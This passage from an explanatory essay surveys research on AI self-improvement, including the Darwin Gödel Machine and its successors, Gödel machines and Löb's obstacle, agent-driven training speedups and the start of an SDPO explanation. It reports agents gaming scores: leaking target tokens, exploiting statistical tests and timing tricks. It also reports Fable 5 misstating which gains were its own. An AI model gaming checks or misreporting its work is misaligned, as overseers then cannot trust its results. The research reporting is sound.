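| Automated tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Comprehension score, out of 15 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

The students were faster and more accurate with Copilot but understood the application no better. The small drop in comprehension is not statistically significant. Everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour of working with the application, which probably explains some of the gain in speed. That practice should also have improved their comprehension, so the lack of improvement is more striking.

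One student passed all 13 tests by pasting Copilot's first answer and then scored poorly on the questions. The students who understood the most went back from writing code to reading it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Those who checked more may have learned more as a result, or they may have been stronger programmers to begin with.

The study measured the students' understanding and did not assess Copilot. If the tests pass, it hardly matters whether people understand a single small feature. It matters more if they keep approving changes they don't understand, because after a few hundred there may be nobody left who can explain the program.

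### Whether agents' code stays easy to change

A program can pass all its tests while becoming harder to change. Bun is some early evidence that code written by agents can remain workable. Its first stable Rust release came a few months after the port, and the release notes that Willison quotes list more than 2,900 fixed issues and many new features. But Claude had translated a design made by people, so Bun is little evidence of how workable a design made by agents would remain.

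In late 2025, many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than code written by people. By mid-2026 they considered the two roughly equal, though not everyone agreed. These are opinions from people who also had far more code to look after, since the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which agents did shape the design. OpenAI's engineers started with an empty repository and had Codex write even the first files. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and three engineers directing Codex had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. That rate had risen over the five months, whereas one would expect it to fall if the code had become badly tangled.

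This is still weak evidence, because the number of pull requests doesn't show how difficult they were, and five months is short compared with the years Naur's compiler took to deteriorate. Better models could also make any decay harder to see for a while, by coping with code that earlier models couldn't have handled. To separate decay from model improvement, researchers would have to give the same model the same new tasks on an early and a late version of the program, and see whether it fails more often on the late one.

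## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Sumner and Toub decided what their agents would change and whether the result was good enough. An agent that improved itself would have to make both decisions about its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest design for such a system, a program that can rewrite any part of itself but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

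### What the Gödel machine has to know

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, a second program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms, which are statements it may take as given. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the axioms describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the machine's own initial program, symbol by symbol
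- whatever its designers know about its environment
- its goal, as a formula for how well it is doing that also counts the cost of computing time

A program that contains its own description sounds circular, because the description would seem to need a description of itself, and so on. Schmidhuber points out that this is no obstacle, since a program can print its own text. An English instruction can do the same:

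Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The quoted half doesn't have to contain itself, because its words are used for both halves.

The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

utility of switching to it now > utility of continuing to search.

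The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so a small gain that would block a larger one fails the test. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is therefore the best one available to it, provided the axioms do not contradict one another. The machine only needs to prove which side is larger, so it doesn't need to calculate the exact gain from a rewrite that takes almost no time and doubles the speed of the proof searcher.

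Even this machine cannot observe itself completely. Some values in its memory, such as the position of the instruction it is executing, change while it reads them. It can only sometimes work out these values from its code.

### Why the proofs are out of reach

Gödel also showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine cannot make an improvement unless it can prove that the change will help. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, arguing that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers usually try a change and measure the result instead of proving that it will help.

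To prove that a change would improve an agent built around a language model, one would need axioms that describe which problems users will bring and how up to a trillion weights will respond to them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful but may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup, depending on the model's training. Nobody can yet derive such effects from the weights.

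### The difficulty of trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that the action is good, and it wants to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it must prove that anything the successor proves is true. Because the two machines share the same axioms, this amounts to the first machine proving that its own proofs are reliable.

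A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Write □P for "the axioms prove P". Löb showed that if the axioms prove

□P → P,

then they also prove P. A machine that could prove this formula for every statement P could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 = 1. So a consistent machine can't give a general endorsement to a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it has the successor's complete source code.

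The machine could endorse a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only endorse one with still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem, especially for machines that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem does not limit a system in this way if it relies on tests instead of proofs, but tests cannot guarantee what its successor will do.

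### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the scaffold of a coding agent and tests each new version on programming tasks. It does not change the weights of the language models inside the agent. The first version of the agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. Each round has five steps:

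1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those that score well and have few children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, a short guide to that code, the log of a task the parent failed, and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
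4. **Test the child.** It attempts 10 tasks, and if it does well enough, 50 more. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the best agents get a further 140.
5. **Update the archive.** The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solved half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. One that solved 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the system still chooses it occasionally. This proved useful, because the ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored below their own parents.

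After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks.

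| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad edit became the starting point for every later one, and the system made almost no progress. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed, but the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. So most of the gain did not require an improved agent to make the edits. The remaining 11 points are a rough estimate of what self-modification added, though some of them may come from extra computation, since the full system cost more than twice as much to run.

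Those 11 points aren't evidence of self-knowledge either, because later agents had better tools for editing any program, including their own code.

### How much understanding the edits took

The original file tool could only show or overwrite a whole file. One descendant replaced overwriting with a command that swaps one piece of text for another and makes no change if the old text appears more than once, which prevents edits in the wrong place. The agent also wrote tests for the command. Other agents gained the ability to view part of a file, to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, and to consider earlier attempts before making another.

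These are sensible edits to a small, readable program. All of the agent's code fitted into the diagnosis prompt alongside the logs, whereas Bun was several times too long for a context window. Even so, only 51.3% of the agents that the full system produced on SWE-bench could still do basic code editing, and testing removed the rest.

In the Polyglot experiment, o1 diagnosed the failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits, and o3-mini attempted the tasks. Any understanding behind the edits came from code and logs that an outsider could have read equally well, so no model had to know anything about its own weights.

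Some of the improvements also worked with other models. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the scaffold developed on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. The scaffold developed on Polyglot helped other models less, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 35.6% to 36.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3%. Many of the Polyglot edits may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. If so, trial and selection adapted the scaffold to o3-mini's weaknesses without anyone first describing them.

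Selection favours whatever raises the score, and some variants gamed their measure instead of solving the problem behind it.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, distinguishes changes to an agent's scaffold from changes to its model. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to undo, but model changes can carry over to many kinds of task. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested only scaffold changes.

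### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by correlating the scores used to choose parent agents with the best result among each parent's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

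They therefore rated each agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

rating = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

If an agent solved 5 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 16 of 20 and 9 of 10, its rating is 30/40, or 75%. These ratings correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, even when the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant. In practice, this record of an agent's descendants replaces a proof about its future. Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect version of the rating would be enough to make a Gödel machine's decisions, under simplifying assumptions such as repeatable tests and proofs that use no resources.

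The low correlations bear on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that the ability to design better systems keeps pace with general capability. Among these agents, programming skill poorly predicted which would have the best descendants. But the agents were all similar, and tests on a few dozen tasks are noisy, and both factors lower correlations. A much more capable model might still be much better at designing systems.

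With the same starting agent and 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%. That is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck. The difference in computing time is clearer, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than the best human-designed agent using the same model.

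### Better diagnosis

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead improves how the system diagnoses an agent's failures. Earlier systems based each edit on one failure, which may have had causes specific to that task. The new system can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

A simple model in the paper shows why comparison should help. If an edit targets one suspected part of the scaffold at random, the chance that it fixes a fault is

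s × (faulty suspects / all suspects),

where s is the chance of repairing a part that really is faulty. Suppose a failed task depends on eight parts, two of them faulty, and s is 0.8. The chance is then 20%. If another agent's success on the same task clears four of the sound parts, the chance doubles to 40%. This assumes that the comparison never clears a faulty part.

Using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same scaffold. Liu and colleagues report that the comparison method also beat the single-failure method at lower cost, so understanding a failure can save a good deal of testing.

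### Rewriting the improver as well

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the diagnosis step by hand, and the agents could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step part of the program that the agents can edit. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that proposes changes to both parts.

This matters most outside programming, where an agent that gets better at its task, such as reviewing papers, may not get better at rewriting its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each version of the system five times and reported the median score on new tasks. The tasks were to predict which papers a conference accepted and to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's performance while it learns to move.

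| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the improving part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The original agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. Hyperagents did not beat the hand-adapted system by a statistically significant margin, but it needed no hand adaptation. On Polyglot, its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

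The improving part added a memory that lasted between rounds and a way to track how earlier versions performed. These changes also helped on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improving part produced a median gain of zero on this task in 50 rounds, while improving parts developed on the other two tasks produced large gains.

When the system could change how it improved itself, it began keeping better records, which Blandfort and Pawar had suggested as a substitute for introspection. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. People still chose the tests, and in the main experiments the models' weights and the method for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

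Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, applied a similar design to optimization algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem. One agent edits the algorithm, and another edits the instructions for both agents. Starting from a very basic algorithm, the system found versions that outperformed human-designed algorithms on three kinds of problem.

### The argument that introspection is necessary

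*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that self-improvement cannot last without introspection, which it defines as a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and target its modifications. Experiments such as concept injection test a different capacity, that of reporting an internal state.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. He proposed that a machine above some critical level of complexity could also produce machines more complex than itself, and that it would need to carry a description of itself to do so. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang build on this idea and propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a system would need introspection to cross.

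The mathematics comes from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which generalizes the trick in the self-copying sentence. Take any procedure that works on the text of a program, such as counting its characters or running it one step at a time. The theorem guarantees that some program carries out this procedure on its own text, without anyone giving it that text. More exactly, for every computable procedure g that takes a program and an input x, there is a program e such that

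e(x) = g(e, x)

for every x. If g counts characters, e is a program that reports its own length.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this to construct a program that runs a copy of itself inside a simulated computer and can modify any part of itself. They prove that, in their formal setting, complete self-modification needs this kind of design. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, and that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine in a sense they define.

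The step from these proofs to language models is an analogy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present the threshold as a hypothesis and have no measure of a language model's complexity. Their view that current models fall below it is a judgement about how the models are built, and they say it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

They also point to evidence that self-improvement tends to stall. Models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and revising without outside feedback can make their reasoning worse. They note that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on tests that people supply.

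### Testing the argument against systems that select

Kleene's theorem gives a program access to its own design, but not an understanding of it. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine already had this kind of access to their scaffolds.

The agents also came close to simulating themselves, since each round ran a modified copy of an agent on sample tasks and recorded the result. If that counts as introspection, trial and selection already includes it, at least for the scaffold, and the argument is no reason to expect these systems to stall. If introspection has to mean understanding why the design works, the proofs do not show that improvement requires it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could reply that the language model is what needs improving, whose weights these agents could neither read nor change. Access to the weights would remove that limit only if the agent could also find useful changes to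 make.

Dependence on outside tests is a separate problem. Even with a complete self-model, an agent would not know which bugs its users care about, and even the Gödel machine gets its goal from its designers. According to Ren and colleagues, the success of EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on a person who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Researchers now use benchmarks for much of that work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but somebody still has to judge whether the evaluators are getting better.

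Evolution is a difficult case for the argument. Organisms carry a description of themselves in their DNA, as von Neumann's design requires, but they do not simulate themselves before reproducing. Variation and selection have nevertheless produced more complex organisms over billions of years. But evolution was extremely slow, and an AI company has to pay for every trial.

The agents' results count against the claim that an AI must understand its own weights to make any progress, but they are limited evidence about sustained progress. The runs lasted around a hundred rounds, and the fixed models probably limited what any scaffold could achieve. A more direct test would compare two equally skilled agents, one improving its own design and the other improving an unfamiliar agent's, with the same code, logs and budget. If introspection matters in the way Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest, the agent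 working on itself should keep finding improvements after the other has stopped.

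## AI speeding up the training of models against a fixed score

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its scaffold but did not change the weights of its language models. To get better weights, an AI has to work on the training code and recipe. Several companies and researchers now have AI agents do this in a simple loop. The agent proposes a change, runs the code with it, and keeps the change only if a fixed score improves. The score might be training time or how well the trained model predicts text.

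An agent can speed up training without knowing why a change helps, as long as some of its proposals are good and a test can identify them. Suppose one proposal in 20 works, and each success makes training 1% faster. After 1,000 proposals the agent has kept about 50 changes, and training runs 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6 times as fast. An agent that understood training better might succeed with one proposal in five, and would then get the same gain from 250 tests. Better understanding therefore reduces the number of tests needed, which matters most when each test takes a lot of time or compute.

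### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to improve code. An engineer supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator, a second program that scores candidates. The models then write changed versions of the working program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct programs with the best scores go into the database that later rounds start from.

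One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini itself. A kernel is a small routine that performs one calculation on a chip, and this one multiplies large tables of numbers by dividing them into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The second figure is much smaller because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training time. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%. For that to save 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%. One percent is still a considerable saving on a training run of that size, and the search took days of automated experiments,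 while experts would have needed weeks.

The task suited the loop very well because a program can check that a new kernel gives the same product as the old one and can time it quickly. It made no difference that Gemini was working on its own training, since any model that writes code equally well could have proposed the same change.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A change to the training recipe is harder to test, because it affects what the model learns. Somebody has to train a model to see the result, so researchers usually train a very small one. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the programmer Keller Jordan started, people compete to train a language model with 124 million weights until its loss falls to 3.28. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training:

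loss = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27.

METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of human work, based partly on interviews with two of the most active contributors. At that rate the whole speedup took about 5,500 hours, though METR calls the estimate very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work, which suggests that even people who understand training well rely on trial and error.

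The first AI contributions were modest. METR found four records credited to AI agents alongside a human, and judged none of them to be deep. One came from a system called Station, which found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran the loop on a version of the same problem. In each round a model proposed 80 ideas, some combining earlier successes and some meant to be new, and an automatic system tested them. Within ten rounds the best recipe had cut training from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry took 2.1 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's recipes kept improving from round to round, but those from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off. GPT-5 still found better recipes when given earlier results than when it produced the same number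 of ideas without them.

Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, also has agents improve training code by running experiments. METR mentions that the project has sped up the training of nanochat, another small language model.

### Eighteen models in 153 runs

Reports of AI contributions favour successes, as METR (2026) warns in a review of such evidence, so they are a poor guide to how often the loop works. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, also published its unsuccessful runs, which makes its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) more useful.

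It used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. In one step, the model processes a batch of text and training adjusts every weight once. The agents worked on the optimizer, the rule that decides how far to move each weight, and on related settings. Each run had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a well-tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and they knew that a better one existed. The best human claim, which the contest had not yet accepted, was 2,600. For a recipe that needs s steps, the share of the gap closed is

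(3,290 − s) / (3,290 − 2,600).

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Closing 82% of the gap meant cutting the number of steps by 17%, compared with 21% for the human claim. Training time didn't necessarily fall by 17%, because some optimizers do more calculation per step. Fable got down to 3,010 steps in the first 24 hours, then needed more than a week to cut about as many again.

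The runs differed in length because Prime Intellect continued only the most promising ones, but Fable and Opus 5 also led when the company compared models over the same time or the same number of experiments. Smaller differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after a day.

### Which changes won

The winning recipes combined several kinds of change to the optimizer and its settings:

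- better preconditioning, which rescales each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it
- upper and lower limits on the size of the weights and of the adjustments
- keeping the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, high for longer before reducing it
- averaging the weights from several points near the end of training

None of these was fundamentally new. Prime Intellect found that all the winning techniques resembled published methods, and that almost every model came up with the same ones. The models had no internet access, so they presumably drew on their training data.

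People's progress in the speedrun also came mainly from existing ideas. METR sorted the human and AI records by where the idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques for 3.0-fold and inventions for 1.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give roughly the total speedup. An agent that recombines known methods well can therefore make a lot of progress, at least until it runs out of them.

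An earlier experiment suggests this limit is real. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could read other people's entries online, and Opus cut training to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

### How much the agents understood

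If nearly all the models had the same ideas, the ideas can't explain why Fable closed ten times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect attributes the difference to how the models ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after a single bad result, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change because of its own bugs.

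Stronger models repeated borderline tests. After adopting a change, they checked whether earlier changes still helped, and they went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new change had made them useless. In the May experiment, agents had tended to add components without removing any, and Prime Intellect concluded that the agents had no good mental model of how the components interacted. An especially thorough removal of unneeded components from one recipe then saved about 20 steps.

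Fable also tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. Yudkowsky had given such combinations as an example of what evolution handles badly. A hundred possible changes form 4,950 pairs, which is too many to try at random when each test means training a model. An agent therefore needs some idea of which changes might work together.

The agents also had to understand the test. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs was below 3.27859, a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts. It gave the agents an estimate of the random variation that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself. In 42, it also discovered that results vary slightly even from identical starting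 weights, because the chips' calculations are not exactly repeatable. This second kind of variation is much smaller, so by comparing two recipes from the same starting weights, an agent could detect differences that an ordinary comparison using the same amount of computing would have missed.

Theory was less reliable than testing. The optimizer Muon repeatedly applies a formula,

x → ax + bx³ + cx⁵,

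to bring certain numbers close to 1. With the standard values of a, b and c, the numbers ended up between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 calculated values that brought them to between 0.999 and 1.001, which looked like a clear improvement. When it trained a model with them, the loss was 3.289 instead of 3.287, slightly worse, and Kimi revised its hypothesis.

As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents needed no knowledge of their own weights. They were improving a small GPT, which was a separate model from both Claude and Kimi.

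### Faster models and faster researchers

Anthropic runs a similar test on each model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

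Anthropic cautions that the figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't represent a speedup of real training. Fable's 17% may have been harder to achieve than many of the gains in this test, because people had already tuned the speedrun recipe. The comparison between models is more informative, with the newer model's version running about 17 times as fast as the older one's on the same starting code.

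A research team would speed up by much less than that. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. The study was a pilot, and it compared a newer model with an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

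Models have kept improving at this kind of task. In November 2026, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its strong performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### When each test is expensive

The agents in Prime Intellect's May experiment carried out about 10,000 training runs in about 14,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 each. If training a leading model takes 10 million chip-hours, one such run would use as many chip-hours as about 7 million of the small ones, so a company can't try thousands of recipes at full size and keep the best.

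Researchers have to test most changes on small models and hope that the results hold for large ones. Kernels are largely an exception, because engineers can time one on the real chip, with tables of the real size, without training anything.

Methods from small training contests sometimes carry over to large models. Jordan's contest produced Muon, which the developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted. But METR warns that training a model with 124 million weights is probably very different from training one with 100 billion or more, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from its speedrun would be useful in real training.

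Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

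Small tests can also lead an agent to throw away good ideas. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the efficiency gains from new algorithms have tended to grow with the amount of computing power. If a change made a small model slightly worse but a large one much better, an agent testing it only on the small model would discard it. Keeping the change would require a reason to expect its benefit to grow with computing power, which one small test can't provide.

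### When the agent games the score

Like some variants of the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents in these experiments sometimes gamed their score. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, agents several times gave the network access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. This lowered the loss, but a model trained that way would be useless for writing text. The researchers then changed the evaluation code to reveal only one token at a time.

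Luck is a subtler problem. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

If the chance for each is 1 in 1,000, it is about 10%. Prime Intellect set its strict rule partly because agents in earlier runs had got past the statistical test by exploiting the number of training runs they could average. Under the new rules, an AI monitor checked every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

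A search can fit the score too closely even without any cheating. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The researchers typically ran a small search first, then had to work out why results on other data lagged behind the score that AlphaEvolve was optimizing.

In another contest, the same run produced both real progress and gaming. The aim is to train a network as quickly as possible to classify the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset with 94% accuracy, and the record on one Nvidia A100 chip was 1.98 seconds. Researchers gave three models five attempts each. Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds, mainly by starting with pictures shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels and moving up to the full 32 by 32. This technique is common in contests with larger pictures, but nobody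 had published it for this one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat the record. Both considered the technique, but Opus wrongly believed that a known solution already used something similar, and never tried it.

The automatic timing measured a 22% improvement from Fable's work, but 7.6% remained after the researchers removed the tricks. Fable had prepared data before the clock started, let the chip cool for a minute before each timed run, and resubmitted equivalent programs hoping to get a faster machine. It often turned to these tricks after it had declared its work finished and the scaffold prompted it to keep improving. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for changes to the training itself, so it could apparently distinguish them from the tricks.

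Fable was less reliable at explaining where its gains came from. At the end of one attempt, it listed several features of the starting code among its own achievements, and gave a starting time of about 12 seconds when the real one was about 2.2. The researchers timed the changes separately to find out which had helped, and ran each solution 200 times to be sure.

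## AI trying to invent a new training method

When agents sped up the training of small models against a fixed score, they mostly recombined published techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can come up with a technique that is new to it and as good as one that people recently invented. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each (equivalent to running one AI chip for 3,000 hours) and no internet access. Each had to find a new method of training a language model that beat a strong existing method. The agents had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

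Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers published in January 2026 and that neither model had seen.

### How SDPO works

SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The usual method for problems with checkable answers, called GRPO, has the model try each question several times. It then gives every token in an answer the same credit:

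credit = score of this answer − average score of all answers to the question.

Suppose a model tries a programming problem eight times, and two of its programs pass the tests. A passing program scores 1 and a failing one scores 0, so the average is 0.25. Each token's credit is its program's score minus that average. Every token in the two passing programs therefore gets 0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25, including the many tokens that were fine. If all eight programs fail, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts.

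Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out that a failed program often produces an error message, which GRPO ignores. In SDPO, the model receives the question again together with this feedback, and recalculates how probable it finds each token of its earlier answer. The credit is now different for each token:

credit = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it).

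In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The mistake is the "+ 1". If the model's probability for the plus sign fell from 90% to 10% after it read the feedback (invented figures), the credit would be ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2, so training would make the plus sign less likely. A token whose probability stays the same gets zero credit. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, located the error in this way without seeing a correct solution.

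The same model is therefore both student and teacher, and the only difference is that the teacher is given the feedback. When a problem gives no feedback beyond right or wrong, SDPO uses one of the model's successful answers instead. On a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% after training with SDPO and 41.2% after training with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

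SDPO lets a model improve itself with very little self-knowledge. The model has to recognize its mistake after reading the error message, but it doesn't have to know how its network produced it. A stronger model could also be the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues use the model as its own teacher because a developer training the strongest model has no stronger one to use.

### What the two agents produced

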